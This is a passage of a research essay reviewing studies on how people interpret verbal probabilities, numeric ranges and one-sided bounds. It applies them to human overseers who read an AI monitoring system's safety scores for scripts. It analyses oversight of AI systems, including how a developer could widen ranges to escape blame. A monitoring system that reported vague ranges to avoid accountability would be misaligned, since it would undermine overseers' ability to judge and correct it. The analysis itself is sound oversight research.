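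Budescu also describes another remedy, moving the official boundaries to match ordinary usage. He and other colleagues derived new cut-offs from what Americans said the words meant, then applied them to answers from Australia and the United Kingdom. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But this gain comes entirely from changing which answers count as correct. Readers understood the sentences as before, so an author would still need a way to convey a probability above 90%.

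### Why estimates move toward 50%

One cause may be that the scale stops at 0% and 100%. A reader estimating a probability of 95% can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. Careless or uncertain answers therefore pull the average toward the middle, even if no reader tends to moderate what they read.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found evidence that another cause is some people answering "50%" when they don't know what to say. They analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Each person read a forecast of the chance that half of 1,000 civilians in a humanitarian crisis would survive, or the chance that half would die. The forecast gave this chance as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a range ("60% to 90%" or "10% to 40%"), or both. The ranges came from a NATO standard that participants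 had seen just beforehand, although half of the word-only group saw a version without the numbers.

The median estimate in the word-only group was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Among participants who had seen the full standard, 37% of those who then read only a word gave an estimate within one point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. In the word-only format, 11% also gave essentially the same lowest and highest values. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these participants could not translate the word into a number. The forecast may have made this worse, because the closest thing to a probability in the word-only version was the phrase "half of these civilians".

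When Mandel and Irwin excluded the answers near 50%, the remaining estimates were still more moderate for words than for numbers, so guessing doesn't fully explain the difference. They suggest that people start from the middle of the scale and don't move far enough away from it.

### Whether the word helps

Wintle and colleagues tested ways to supply the numbers by showing 924 members of the public forecasts from US intelligence reports. Participants saw the probability word alone, the word with a link to a table, the word with a note that appeared when they pointed at it, or the word followed by its range in brackets. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, an answer of 1% to 15% shares 10 percentage points with an official range of 5% to 20%, and the two ranges together span 19 points, so the answer scores 53%. The average score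 was 32% for the word alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the pop-up note and 66% with brackets.

Fewer than half of the participants who had the table or the note used it even once. Those who did scored 44% with the table and 49% with the note, still well below the brackets group. This suggests that people need to see the numbers each time, without having to click for a definition.

The next table shows a simpler measure, the share of best estimates that fell within the official range. The 2012 and 2014 figures come from Wintle and colleagues' summary.

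| Study | No numbers in the sentence | Word and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | 47% | 59% | not tested |
| US survey, 2012 | 19–21% | 30% | not tested |
| International study, 2014 | 27% | 40% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | 59–65% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the official ranges differ. The two experiments on intelligence forecasts used ranges that state both ends and hardly overlap, which may be one reason for their higher scores. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave less moderate estimates for "unlikely" when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "<33%". In every row, scores were 9 to 29 percentage points higher when the sentence included numbers.

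The experiments by Mandel and Irwin and by Wintle and colleagues both put the word first in the combined format, so neither shows whether "60% to 90% (likely)" would be better than "likely (60% to 90%)". Reversing the order would probably improve agreement little, since numbers alone did as well as the combination in Mandel and Irwin's experiment.

The choice of words may still affect what people do. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) compared the IPCC's terms with a vocabulary that replaced negative words such as "unlikely" with positive phrases. Both vocabularies conveyed similar probabilities, but the positive phrases drew more attention to the possibility that the outcome would happen and led to more cautious decisions in a role-playing task. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate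 science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reported eight experiments with 4,150 people, in which readers inferred less scientific agreement from "unlikely" than from "a small probability". If the effect on decisions carries over to AI reports, an overseer may be quicker to approve a script that is "unlikely to cause damage" than one with "a small probability of causing damage", even if both phrases stand for 5%.

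### Misreading or disagreement

The researchers in these experiments asked what probability the authors intended, but participants may have reported their own beliefs instead. Someone who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent might answer "60%" to a sentence that calls it "very likely", even while knowing that the authors meant more than 90%.

The evidence on this is mixed. In the 2009 study, attitudes to climate change had no consistent relationship with how people read the terms. The later studies by Budescu's group found that estimates were related to ideology and beliefs about climate change, although in the US survey, putting numbers in the sentence helped people whatever their views. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates of the intelligence forecasts. Participants in Mandel and Irwin's study are very unlikely to have had settled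 opinions about an invented group of civilians, yet their estimates for words still clustered around 50%.

Random assignment is a stronger answer because people's beliefs should be about the same, on average, in the group that saw numbers and the group that didn't, so beliefs alone can't explain why the groups gave different estimates. Beliefs could explain some of the disagreement that remains when people see numbers. In Mandel and Irwin's numbers-only group, 31% gave a best estimate outside a range that was still on the screen. Some may have disagreed with the analyst, but carelessness is also likely, since about 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values.

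Overseers can misread an estimate or disagree with it, and the two call for different responses. If the screen shows "95%" and the overseer thinks the system reported about 80%, a clearer format could help. It would not help an overseer who knows the system reported 95% but has read the script and puts the chance at 80%, and that overseer may well be right. Experimenters should ask overseers both what the system reported and what they themselves now believe.

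### Fixed vocabularies for AI reports

IPCC authors have reason to use words because, as Budescu and colleagues point out, verbal terms can bridge disagreements between scientists who would not settle on one number. Most AI monitoring systems don't have this reason. A system that scores a script already has numbers, and converting them into words discards information that the overseer may need. For example, on the main server, an overseer should reject a script with a 70% chance of being safe and approve one with an 85% chance, but the IPCC's scale allows "likely" for both. Language models that choose words such as "probably" in their answers are a different case.

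The IPCC's vocabulary also has no term for the script's range of 35% to 95%, which runs from "about as likely as not" well into "very likely". A developer could add a word for wide ranges, but the candidates might disagree in many ways, and each way would need its own word.

Printing the official range beside the word creates another problem, Mandel and Irwin warn, because readers may mistake that range for the uncertainty about the particular event. Suppose all three candidates score a script at exactly 70%, and the screen shows "likely (66–100%)". An overseer could easily think that the candidates' scores range from 66% to 100%. Budescu and colleagues suggested that authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for instance to "likely (80%–90%)". This would be more informative, but an overseer would have to know whether a given range came from the evidence or from the word's official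 definition. Mandel and Irwin prefer numbers without words, which avoids this confusion.

Overseers who read such reports every day might learn a fixed vocabulary better than people who see it once in a survey, but results from specialists are not very promising. The IPCC contributors in Kause and colleagues' survey often departed from their own organisation's definitions. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, despite their training, varied as much as other people when they translated the same words in different contexts.

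## Intelligence forecasts that give one probability or a range

An intelligence analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 5%, and says it could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, is giving a range for one event. This is much closer to a screen that shows "35% to 95%" for a script than the IPCC's "66–100%" is, because the IPCC's range defines the word "likely" and is the same for every "likely" finding. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*, tested how people read forecasts like the analyst's and found several apparent advantages of ranges, including less blame for the forecaster after an attack. Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, had already described what appear to be the same three studies in more detail.

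### Mock warnings of terrorist attacks

In the first study, 305 people from two towns in Oregon each read one report about a possible attack in Washington, D.C. Some reports put the chance at 5% and others at 20%. One group saw only the percentage, and another saw it with a range (1% to 10% for the 5% estimate, 10% to 30% for the 20% estimate). The remaining groups saw a phrase such as "highly unlikely" or a frequency such as "5 out of 100". About half of the readers also got a story that laid out the evidence. Everyone rated the risk from 0 to 10, along with the report's value, the analyst's knowledge and their own trust in the conclusions.

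In the second study, 87 people, mostly graduate and law students, each read four narrative reports about different plots. One report gave no probability, and the others gave 1%, 5% and 10%. A third of the readers were shown these figures as plain probabilities, a third as the analysts' confidence ("we are 5% sure"), and the rest as best estimates with a range. Readers gave their own estimate of the chance of an attack and later rated how credible and coherent the evidence was.

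In the third study, 81 students and graduates read the same reports after learning that the attacks had happened. One summary described a passenger-ship bombing in New York that killed over 900 people. According to the summary, extra security would probably have stopped the attack, and politicians were criticising the intelligence community. Readers then rated how much blame the analysts deserved.

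Every range in these studies came with a best estimate, in a format like "70%, with a range of 35% to 95%". The studies therefore did not test the interval report, which omits the best estimate. Their best estimates also never exceeded 20%.

### How the number and the story affected readers

Dieckmann and colleagues conclude that readers were sensitive to the ambiguity in the range. The dissertation's evidence for this is indirect because its measures don't include a question about how uncertain the probability was. The evidence comes from differences between readers who saw a best estimate with a range and those who saw the same estimate without one. The table gives typical answers in the second study, using an average that reduces the influence of extreme answers.

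| Stated best estimate | Plain probability | "We are x% sure" | Best estimate with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 21.9% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 24.1% |

When the report gave no probability, the typical answer was about 25%. When it gave a single number, answers fell most of the way from there to the analysts' figure, but when it gave a number with a range, they often did not. Readers who saw 5% with a range of 1% to 10% typically answered 13%, above the top of the range. Dieckmann notes that the answer scale had five-point steps and that some people may have used it to express a general feeling of likelihood. All the groups used the same scale, so neither problem explains the gap between them.

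Among readers who saw single numbers, each extra point they gave the story for credibility and coherence was associated with an estimate about 21% higher (for example, a rise from 10% to about 12%). Among readers who saw ranges, the increase was only about 8%. Dieckmann had expected the story to matter more with ranges, because a range gives readers no single number to rely on. But readers who saw ranges also seemed to respond less to the stated probability, and their estimates were closer to those of people who had only a story. The range may simply have made their estimates less predictable, which makes the finding about stories harder to interpret.

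The first study is a better test because the researchers randomly chose who saw the story. The story raised the average risk rating from 4.3 to 4.8 when the forecast gave a single percentage, and from 4.3 to 5.1 when it gave a range. Chance could easily explain the difference between these increases, but the results give no sign that a range protects readers from a persuasive story. For an overseer, the equivalent of the story might be an AI system's fluent explanation of why a script is safe.

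The finding about usefulness comes from the first study. Readers rated the report with a range more favorably when the best estimate was 20% than when it was 5%, while ratings of the other formats changed little. "High probability" here means 20%, so the result does not show that ranges are useful for a script that is probably safe. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the 2010 article gives neither the size of the difference nor a clear reason for it.

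Dieckmann suggests that people struggle with low probabilities and so can't use a range of them. Alternatively, the lower range may have been less useful in itself, because its top was ten times its bottom, compared with three times for the higher range. A range of 1% to 10% doesn't settle whether to take precautions if a missed attack is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a needless precaution. A range of 10% to 30% leaves that decision unsettled only if a missed attack is between about 2.3 and 9 times as bad.

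### Blame after an attack

In the third study, average blame was 5.1 out of 10 for plain probabilities, 4.8 for statements of confidence and 4.1 for ranges. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so this was only a trend. Readers also blamed analysts less when the stated probability was higher, but the higher numbers in ranges don't seem to fully explain the lower blame. A best estimate of 5% with a range up to 10% drew less blame (3.7) than 10% alone (4.9 as a plain probability and 4.4 as a statement of confidence).

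Leaving out the probability did not clearly protect analysts from blame. Analysts whose reports gave only a narrative received an average blame rating of 4.7, about the same as those whose reports included numbers. Dieckmann had thought that fear of blame might be one reason analysts prefer vague forecasts.

Ranges had a clearer advantage in ratings of the source's credibility, at 6.6 compared with 5.2 and 5.8 for the two kinds of single number. However, the group that saw ranges also gave a higher rating to the report with no probability, which was identical for everyone (6.9, compared with 5.6 and 5.7 in the other groups). Either this group happened to include more generous raters, or seeing ranges in some reports improved their opinion of the rest. The blame ratings don't have this problem, because the group that saw ranges gave the report with no probability about the same blame as the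 other groups did on average.

### Whether less blame is good for oversight

Some leniency after a failed forecast is fair. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen one time in 20, and an analyst who admitted that the evidence was thin gave readers information that a bare 5% leaves out. But a range also lets its producer pick the end closer to the outcome afterward, so widening the range never increases the claimed error. Suppose an overseer runs the script and it damages the server. A forecast of "70% safe" was off by 70 percentage points, but a developer whose system reported "35% to 95%" can cite the 35% and claim an error of only 35 points. If the script turns out to be safe, the same developer can cite the 95% and claim an error of 5 points, compared with 30 for the single forecast.

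*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that researchers generally require clearly described events and numerical probabilities to measure accuracy. A range meets the requirement for a numerical probability only if someone decides beforehand which number in it will count. A developer could do this by recording the average report with every range, even if the overseer's screen shows only the range.

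Less blame is therefore a good sign if people are responding to honest uncertainty, but not if forecasters can escape blame by widening their ranges. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether the width of a range affects how people judge the forecaster. They had 246 people read a geologist's forecast that a flood or forest fire had a "20%", "15–25%" or "10–30%" likelihood of spreading a certain distance. The ranges came without a separate best estimate, so they were closer to an interval report. Participants rated the geologist's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, learned that the flood or fire had spread that far, and then rated the geologist again.

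The geologist lost credibility in every format, about as much with a range as with a single number. The loss seemed slightly smaller with the narrow range than with the wide one, but the difference could easily be chance. Participants also judged the three forecasts about equally correct. An earlier experiment with 243 people also found no difference between "20%" and "10–30%". Jenkins and colleagues had predicted that ranges would hold up better, and they suggest that the advantages and disadvantages of precision may have cancelled out. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which people picked the narrower of two estimates as more believable, while others picked it as the one they would doubt more.

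Together with the weak result for blame, this suggests that a modest range offers forecasters little protection. That is reassuring for oversight, but the ranges were at most about 20 points wide, and a 60-point range may work differently.

### When words lose more credibility than numbers

Whether the forecast used a word did matter in Jenkins and colleagues' experiments. The geologist lost more credibility after calling the event "unlikely" than after giving either "20%" or "10–30%". In another experiment, in which 291 people read a forecast about lava from a volcano, "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost significantly more credibility than "20% likelihood" alone. Participants also judged the forecast more correct when it put the number first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", than when it used the word alone. The order of a word and its number may therefore affect how people judge a forecast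 after it fails more than how they understand it.

All of these forecasts appeared to fail. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also tested forecasts that seemed to succeed and found that the advantage of numbers could reverse. Their participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. They then imagined following it, investing after a high forecast and not investing after a low one. Collins and Mandel combined ratings of accuracy, trust, and credit or blame into one measure of credibility.

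Collins and Mandel compared the credibility of advisers who forecast whether a stock would rise, either with a number or in words. After a low forecast, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility if the stock rose, while the one who had said "unlikely" had more if it fell. The format made no difference after high forecasts. They found this pattern with 258 people and again with 601, using 25% and 75% as the numbers the second time.

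Their explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" could be a reason to buy or not to buy. An adviser whose advice sounds clear gets more credit when it works out and more blame when it doesn't. When Collins and Mandel asked people what "unlikely" meant, the average answer was 48%. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people take the word to mean much less than 25% and therefore see it as a bolder forecast.

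They also calculated how far each forecast was from the outcome. This error had almost no correlation with credibility once they accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it turned out well. People seem to have judged the adviser mostly by whether the advice worked. If overseers do the same, their trust in a monitoring system will be a poor guide to how accurate its probabilities are.

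Collins and Mandel didn't test ranges, but their explanation suggests that a wide range might bring the system less blame when a script causes damage and less credit when one runs safely. On the main server, for example, "35% to 95%" includes the approval threshold of 83%, so it doesn't clearly imply that the overseer should approve or reject the script. Less blame and credit would make it harder for an overseer to learn how far to rely on the system.

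### Incentives, repeated use and feedback

Dieckmann's participants earned 10 or 14 dollars regardless of their answers and didn't have to make any decisions, so their ratings of usefulness don't show that ranges improve decisions. Jenkins and colleagues asked for hypothetical choices, such as how much to pay for home insurance. People were willing to pay more after the flood or fire had happened, but the format of the forecast made little difference.

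The forecasters were fictional, so they had nothing to gain from a wider range, whereas a developer who faces complaints after every damaged server may come to prefer the method that produces the widest range. The forecasters were also human, and overseers may not blame a monitoring system the way they would blame an analyst.

The studies also gave people little chance to learn from experience. In Jenkins and colleagues' experiments, each participant saw a single outcome. In Dieckmann's third study, each participant read about four attacks that had all happened, three of them with stated probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. If those probabilities were right and the plots were unrelated, the chance of all three attacks happening would be 1 in 20,000. Readers who blamed the analysts may reasonably have concluded that the forecasts were too low.

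An overseer who reviews hundreds of scripts would get better evidence, but mostly about the scripts they approve. If an approved script does damage, someone will probably notice, but nobody may ever find out whether a rejected script was safe. The overseer will therefore see many of the system's false assurances and few of its false alarms, and could become too cautious by learning from them.

Collins and Mandel propose letting people choose repeatedly between an adviser who uses words and one who uses numbers, while the experimenters control how often each is wrong. The same design would work for ranges. Overseers could choose between a system that reports "70%" and one that reports "35% to 95%" from the same scores, and actually lose time when they make wrong decisions. If they kept choosing the range while losing more time with it, that would show they trusted it more than its results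 justified.

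## Which part of a range readers take as the answer

In experiments, the typical reader of a range usually lands near the middle, while a minority of very roughly 10% to 25% goes to one end. An overseer who acts on one end of "35% to 95%" may run a script that was too risky or block one that was worth running. People misuse ranges in several ways that call for different remedies: some treat every value as equally likely, some lean toward the end they would like to be true, and some lean toward the end that alarms them. Calling all of this anchoring, the psychologists' term for estimates that stay too close to a number a person has just seen, would obscure those differences.

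### How readers picture the inside of a range

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people imagine the values inside a numerical range. Readers could answer that all the values were equally likely, that the middle ones were more likely, or that the ones near the ends were more likely. When they saw only two numbers, most gave one of the first two answers. But EFSA reports that for three different risks, 11%, 8% and 12% of readers thought the values near the ends were more likely. One experiment also offered "none of the above", and people who chose it said they didn't trust the data or the forecaster.

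Readers interpreted ranges in much the same way whether they described a quantity or a probability, so research on ranges, which mostly concerns quantities such as temperatures, may also apply to probabilities. But the correct interpretation may differ. A forecaster's temperature range often summarises a bell curve, so the middle values are more likely. The script's range summarises only three scores, none of them near the midpoint of 65%. If one of these candidate scores is right, a reader who favours the ends of the range is closer to the truth than one who imagines a bell curve.

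Asking people to pick a description might suggest an answer to them, but studies using other methods also found that many people read ranges as flat. Wilmer and Kerns had people draw the data they thought lay behind a bar graph of averages, and one in three drew it spread about evenly over its range. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, used people's probability estimates to work out the shape they had in mind. They told 200 students the average yearly rainfall in an invented town and gave them an interval, such as a 95% chance that a year's total would be within 12 inches of the average. The students then estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of it. On a bell curve, the answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%. Someone who spread the 95% evenly over the interval would say 24%, 48% and 71%. Students more often inferred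 a flat or overly spread-out shape from intervals with high coverage, such as 95%, than from intervals with moderate coverage, such as 75%.

The two projects had different findings about numeracy, or skill with numbers. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to imagine a rough bell curve. In Rinne and Mazzocco's experiment, more numerate students made more accurate estimates overall but were also more prone to flat pictures. This may be because they had less than 20 seconds for each estimate, and cutting the probability in proportion to the width is a quick shortcut that produces a flat picture. Rinne and Mazzocco also thought it implausible that readers would picture the ends as likelier than the middle. They ruled out that picture in advance, so their method could not have detected the one reader in ten who seems to have it.

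Any of these pictures would lead the overseer to the right decision on both servers, because the expected loss of a single decision depends only on the average of the values the overseer imagines. A bell curve, a flat spread and an even split between the two ends all average 65%.

The pictures do change how worthwhile it looks to investigate. The table shows how long an overseer should be willing to spend on learning the right probability before deciding about the main server. (The bell curve has 95% of its area inside the range.)

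| How the overseer pictures "35% to 95%" | Average | Time worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 65% | 6 minutes |
| All values equally likely | 65% | 8 minutes |
| One end or the other, with equal chances | 65% | 42 minutes |
| The three actual scores | 70% | 28 minutes |

So an overseer who pictures a bell curve has little reason to find out which candidate is right, even though the actual scores would justify spending almost half an hour on it.

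Dieckmann and colleagues found that the display can narrow these differences. More people imagined a bell curve when the range came with a best estimate, and simple graphs made people's ideas of the distribution more alike. According to EFSA, a plain curve did this better than a box plot, which marks the middle and spread of a set of values. EFSA recommends describing the distribution whenever a range appears. For the script, that would mean showing three dots on a line. A smooth curve would mislead readers by suggesting that values near 65% had the most support.

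### Leaning toward the preferred end

When readers are given only a range, they have to decide which of its values to take seriously, and they seem to decide partly by what they want. In two studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that readers' motives and worldviews affected how they pictured the values inside a range. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Differences in people's understanding of numbers therefore don't fully explain the effect, and a course in probability might not do much to prevent it.

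An overseer's motives could favor either end of the range. Someone with a deadline that depends on the script has a reason to think the 95% is probably about right, while someone who will have to answer to the company's management for any damage has a reason to prefer the 35%. Both could defend their choice, since both numbers are on the screen.

The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct reading clear. EFSA notes that a graph of the distribution eliminated it in one case, and concludes that people read ranges in a motivated way only when they have the opportunity. That conclusion is a little too strong, since some readers still thought the extreme values were more likely when a graph and a description showed otherwise.

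Printing the distribution is harder for candidate truth features than for a forecast with a bell curve, because a developer who doesn't know which candidate is right has no correct distribution to print. Showing the three scores would at least stop an overseer from imagining that most of the evidence lay near 95%, or near 35%, but an overseer with a deadline could still decide that the 95% candidate was the one to trust.

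The finding also doesn't show that a point estimate would be safer, because Dieckmann and colleagues measured how people interpreted ranges. A person who dislikes an estimate of "70%" can't reinterpret it as easily as a range, but can still decide that the system is wrong. To find out which is safer, experimenters would have to give overseers with opposite motives either the range or the average, and see which format brought their decisions closer together.

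### Leaning toward the alarming end

Economists have found that when estimates of a risk disagree, people give more weight to the worse one. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine having to move to one of two areas. Area A had pollution that could cause a nerve disease, and two studies had estimated the risk, for example at 110 and 240 cases per million people. Area B had one known risk, which a computer program changed until the person found the two areas equally attractive. Someone who gave the two studies equal weight would find them equally attractive when Area B's risk was 175 cases per million.

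The range came from two sources that gave different numbers, so this is closer to an interval report than a forecaster's own range would be. The median answers for this pair of studies were between 175 and 185, so the typical person roughly averaged the two estimates. A sizeable minority ignored one study altogether. The table shows answers by the order in which people read the estimates and whether they were told that one study was more recent.

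| Order of the estimates | Told that the second was newer | People | Mean answer | Took 110 | Took 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | no | 58 | 191 | 0 | 13 |
| 240, then 110 | no | 29 | 170 | 4 | 1 |
| 110, then 240 | yes | 94 | 197 | 0 | 23 |
| 240, then 110 | yes | 74 | 159 | 18 | 0 |

Of the 59 people who settled on one end, 58 chose the estimate they had read last. This is partly reasonable if the last study is also the newest, since newer research may be better. But people also did this, to a lesser extent, when the studies were shown without dates and they were told that the order was arbitrary.

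Readers' answers depended more on the order of the two risks than on alarm at the higher one. Without dates, the mean answer was 191 when the higher risk came last, equivalent to giving it 62% of the weight. When it came first, it got 46%. The average over both orders was 54%, only slightly more than equal weight, and with dates it was 53%.

Another part of the survey, about a fatal lymph cancer, gives better evidence of alarm. Viscusi and colleagues told everyone that the studies gave an average risk of 130 cases per million. For one group the studies ranged from 125 to 155, and for another they ranged from 105 to 135. The median answer was 130 in both groups, but the mean was significantly higher in the group whose range extended further above 130. If people had only drifted toward the middle of the range, the other group's mean would have fallen toward 120, but it stayed at 130.4. So the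 possibility of a much higher risk influenced some people's answers, while the possibility of a much lower one didn't. The script's range also extends further in the alarming direction, because 35% is farther from the average of 70% than 95% is.

These answers may reflect a dislike of uncertainty rather than a belief about the risk. A person who found Area A as unattractive as a known risk of 240 might have thought the true risk was about 175 but disliked not knowing. A better explanation of the range could correct a wrong belief but might not change a dislike of uncertainty. An overseer who disliked uncertainty that much would make the same immediate decision as one who believed the worst figure.

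An overseer given the range "35% to 95%" would have to put more than about 80% of the weight on the upper end to approve the script on the main server, and more than 75% on the lower end to reject it on the test server. The mean answers in the table never put more than about 67% of the weight on one study. If overseers behaved similarly, the average weighting would not change the decision on either server. The danger would come from people who put all the weight on one end, as between 17% and 24% of each group did.

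Because of the order effect, overseers might respond differently to "35% to 95% likely to be safe", which ends with the reassuring number, than to "5% to 65% likely to be unsafe", which contains the same information but ends with the alarming one. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the experiment would be inexpensive. People may not respond to two numbers in a single phrase as they do to two studies read one after the other.

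Later work reports a stronger pull toward bad news. *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (Viscusi, 1997) found that people gave "inordinate weight" to the higher of two conflicting assessments of an environmental risk, whether the source was government or industry. Viscusi called this an extreme violation of rationality. *Smoking Status and Public Responses* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) found that smokers gave less weight to the higher assessment than nonsmokers did and were more likely to average the two. Smokers may worry less about risks in general, or they may have got into the habit of discounting bad news. *Updating subjective risks in the presence of conflicting information* tested for similar alarmism about climate change and found that the source of the information and its ambiguity can affect different people differently. A developer therefore can't correct for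 alarm by shifting every range by a fixed amount.

In an experiment by Johnson and Slovic, people read that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in 1 person per million, but that the risk could be as low as zero or as high as 10 per million. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one. EFSA cites a lower figure from Johnson and Slovic's research, with 22% of people focusing on the highest value. The researchers also found that, on average, people agreed that a lower end of zero meant the government could be wrong and the true risk could be higher. People were less likely to worry when the range started at 1 in 10 million. The effect was small, but readers might be similarly suspicious of a monitoring system that reported "0% to 60%".

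EFSA accepts that a minority of readers will focus on the ends of any range, and suggests that communicators could choose a narrower range to make the ends less extreme, though critics may then accuse them of hiding the higher values. This problem is much worse with only three candidates, because cutting the highest and lowest scores would leave only "80%", which would hide the disagreement completely and might discard the one candidate that was right.

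### What readers make of a wide range

People see a wide range as uncertain before they learn what happened, but as correct afterward.

In five experiments with 923 people, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, described forecasts by two teams of climate scientists. In one example, one team predicted that temperatures would rise by 1.1 to 6.4 degrees and the other predicted 2.2 to 5.4 degrees. Most people said that the wide interval conveyed more uncertainty. When the researchers asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, although it contains every value in the narrow one and so is at least as likely to be right.

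It is reasonable to associate a wide range with ignorance, because someone who knows more about a subject can usually be more precise. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between -35 and 35 degrees is almost certain to be right, but it is useless. The association is more dangerous when an interval report gives a narrow range, because an overseer may take "91% to 96%" as a sign of knowledge when all the candidates have relied on the same misleading feature.

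Once the outcome is known, readers care mostly about whether it fell inside the range. In one experiment in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 248 people read two geologists' forecasts of how far floodwater would extend. One gave a 50% probability of 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% probability of 2 to 9 km. The water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all within the wide range but outside the narrow one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people rated the wide forecast 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2. Yet both geologists could have had the same expectations about the flood, and a well-calibrated 50% interval should miss half the time.

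The edges of a range even outweighed the best guess inside it. In another experiment, lava flowed 45 km. One forecast had given 35 km as the most likely distance, with a range of 20 to 40 km, and another had given 25 km, with a range of 10 to 50 km. The forecast with the worse best guess got the better ratings, because its range included the outcome. (Different people judged the two forecasts, so nobody was comparing them directly.)

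Teigen and colleagues also tested outcomes near the middle of a range. They told 180 students that one expert expected the water level in a lake to rise by 40 cm, while another expected 20 to 60 cm. Students judged the range about equally correct when the water rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and much less correct when it rose by 70 cm. They judged the single number less correct with each step away from 40 cm. Ratings of the experts' competence and trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

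This seems to contradict Jenkins and colleagues, whose geologist lost about as much credibility with a range as with a single number. The results probably differ because their range was a probability, such as "10–30%", and this one is a distance. A flood that extends 8 km falls inside "2 to 9 km", but a flood either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome can fall inside "10–30%". Likewise, the outcome for a single script can't fall inside "35% to 95%" and make the system look right.

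The effect might return when overseers look at a long record. An overseer would probably think the label "35% to 95%" was correct if 94 of the 100 scripts given it had been safe, but might think it was wrong if 97 had been, though the two records hardly differ. A count of 94 would also look no worse than 65, even though a system that labels such safe scripts "35% to 95%" makes overseers block or investigate many of them needlessly. Comparing the record with the average report would reveal this.

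### Reports that give only one bound

A worst-case report avoids some of these problems because it contains only one number. For the script, a developer could print it as "35%", "at least 35%" or "70%, but 35% in the worst case", but each version creates its own problems.

When "35%" appears alone, it looks like a point estimate, and an overseer who reads it that way will wrongly reject the script on the test server. An overseer who learns that the system always shows its most cautious score may try to correct for this, but can't tell from the number how much to correct, because the other two candidates might have scored the script at 36% or at 95%.

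Writing "at least 35%" makes clear that the number is a lower bound, but it also changes the emphasis. In his review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen describes an experiment in which he and Sigrid Møyner Hohle told people that a glacier had either an "over 30%" or an "under 50%" chance of shrinking to half its size, and asked them for reasons. People who read "over 30%" mostly explained why the ice would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly explained why the melting would slow down. A probability of 40% fits both statements, but the wording determined which outcome people thought about, and the statement with the lower number made melting sound more likely.

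In the script, the bound that a developer chooses out of caution may sound encouraging, while the optimistic bound may sound like a warning. "At least 35% likely to be safe" probably directs attention to safety, and so does its equivalent, "at most 65% likely to be unsafe", which makes the danger sound limited. The system's most optimistic score, whether written as "at most 95% likely to be safe" or "at least 5% likely to be unsafe", directs attention to the damage.

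EFSA reports that most people took "over 30%" to mean a probability quite close to 30%, although the phrase allows anything up to 100%. Teigen explains this by the ordinary rules of conversation. A speaker who thought the chance was about 80% would have said "over 70%", because that is more informative, so a listener can infer that the true value isn't far above the number mentioned. This inference is sensible with human speakers but fails with a worst-case report, which shows 35% even when the average is 70%.

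An overseer who reads "at least 35%" may therefore think more about safety while still assuming a probability of perhaps 40%. The experiments asked people for reasons and estimates, not for a decision to approve or reject, so it is unknown which effect would determine the overseer's decision.

One-sided statements can also suggest a trend. Teigen reports that people expect tomorrow to be warmer than today if the forecast temperature is "above" some number, and colder if it is "below" some number. Experts who revise an estimate also seem more consistent if they say "more than" both times than if they switch to "less than". If a monitoring system gave a lower bound for a script on Monday and an upper bound on Tuesday, readers could therefore think its estimate had changed when its scores had stayed the same.

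For the version with a best estimate, "70%, but 35% in the worst case", the closest evidence is a 2019 study in which Howe and colleagues gave people climate predictions with a most likely value. According to Teigen's summary, people trusted the predictions less when they came with only a worst case than when they came with a complete range. The obvious explanation is that a worst case on its own looks one-sided, as though the scientists wanted to frighten people. If the result carries over to AI reports, "70%, with a range of 35% to 95%" would be more credible than 70% with only the lower end. However, Teigen thinks it is still unknown whether people generally find one-sided estimates more or less trustworthy than complete ranges.

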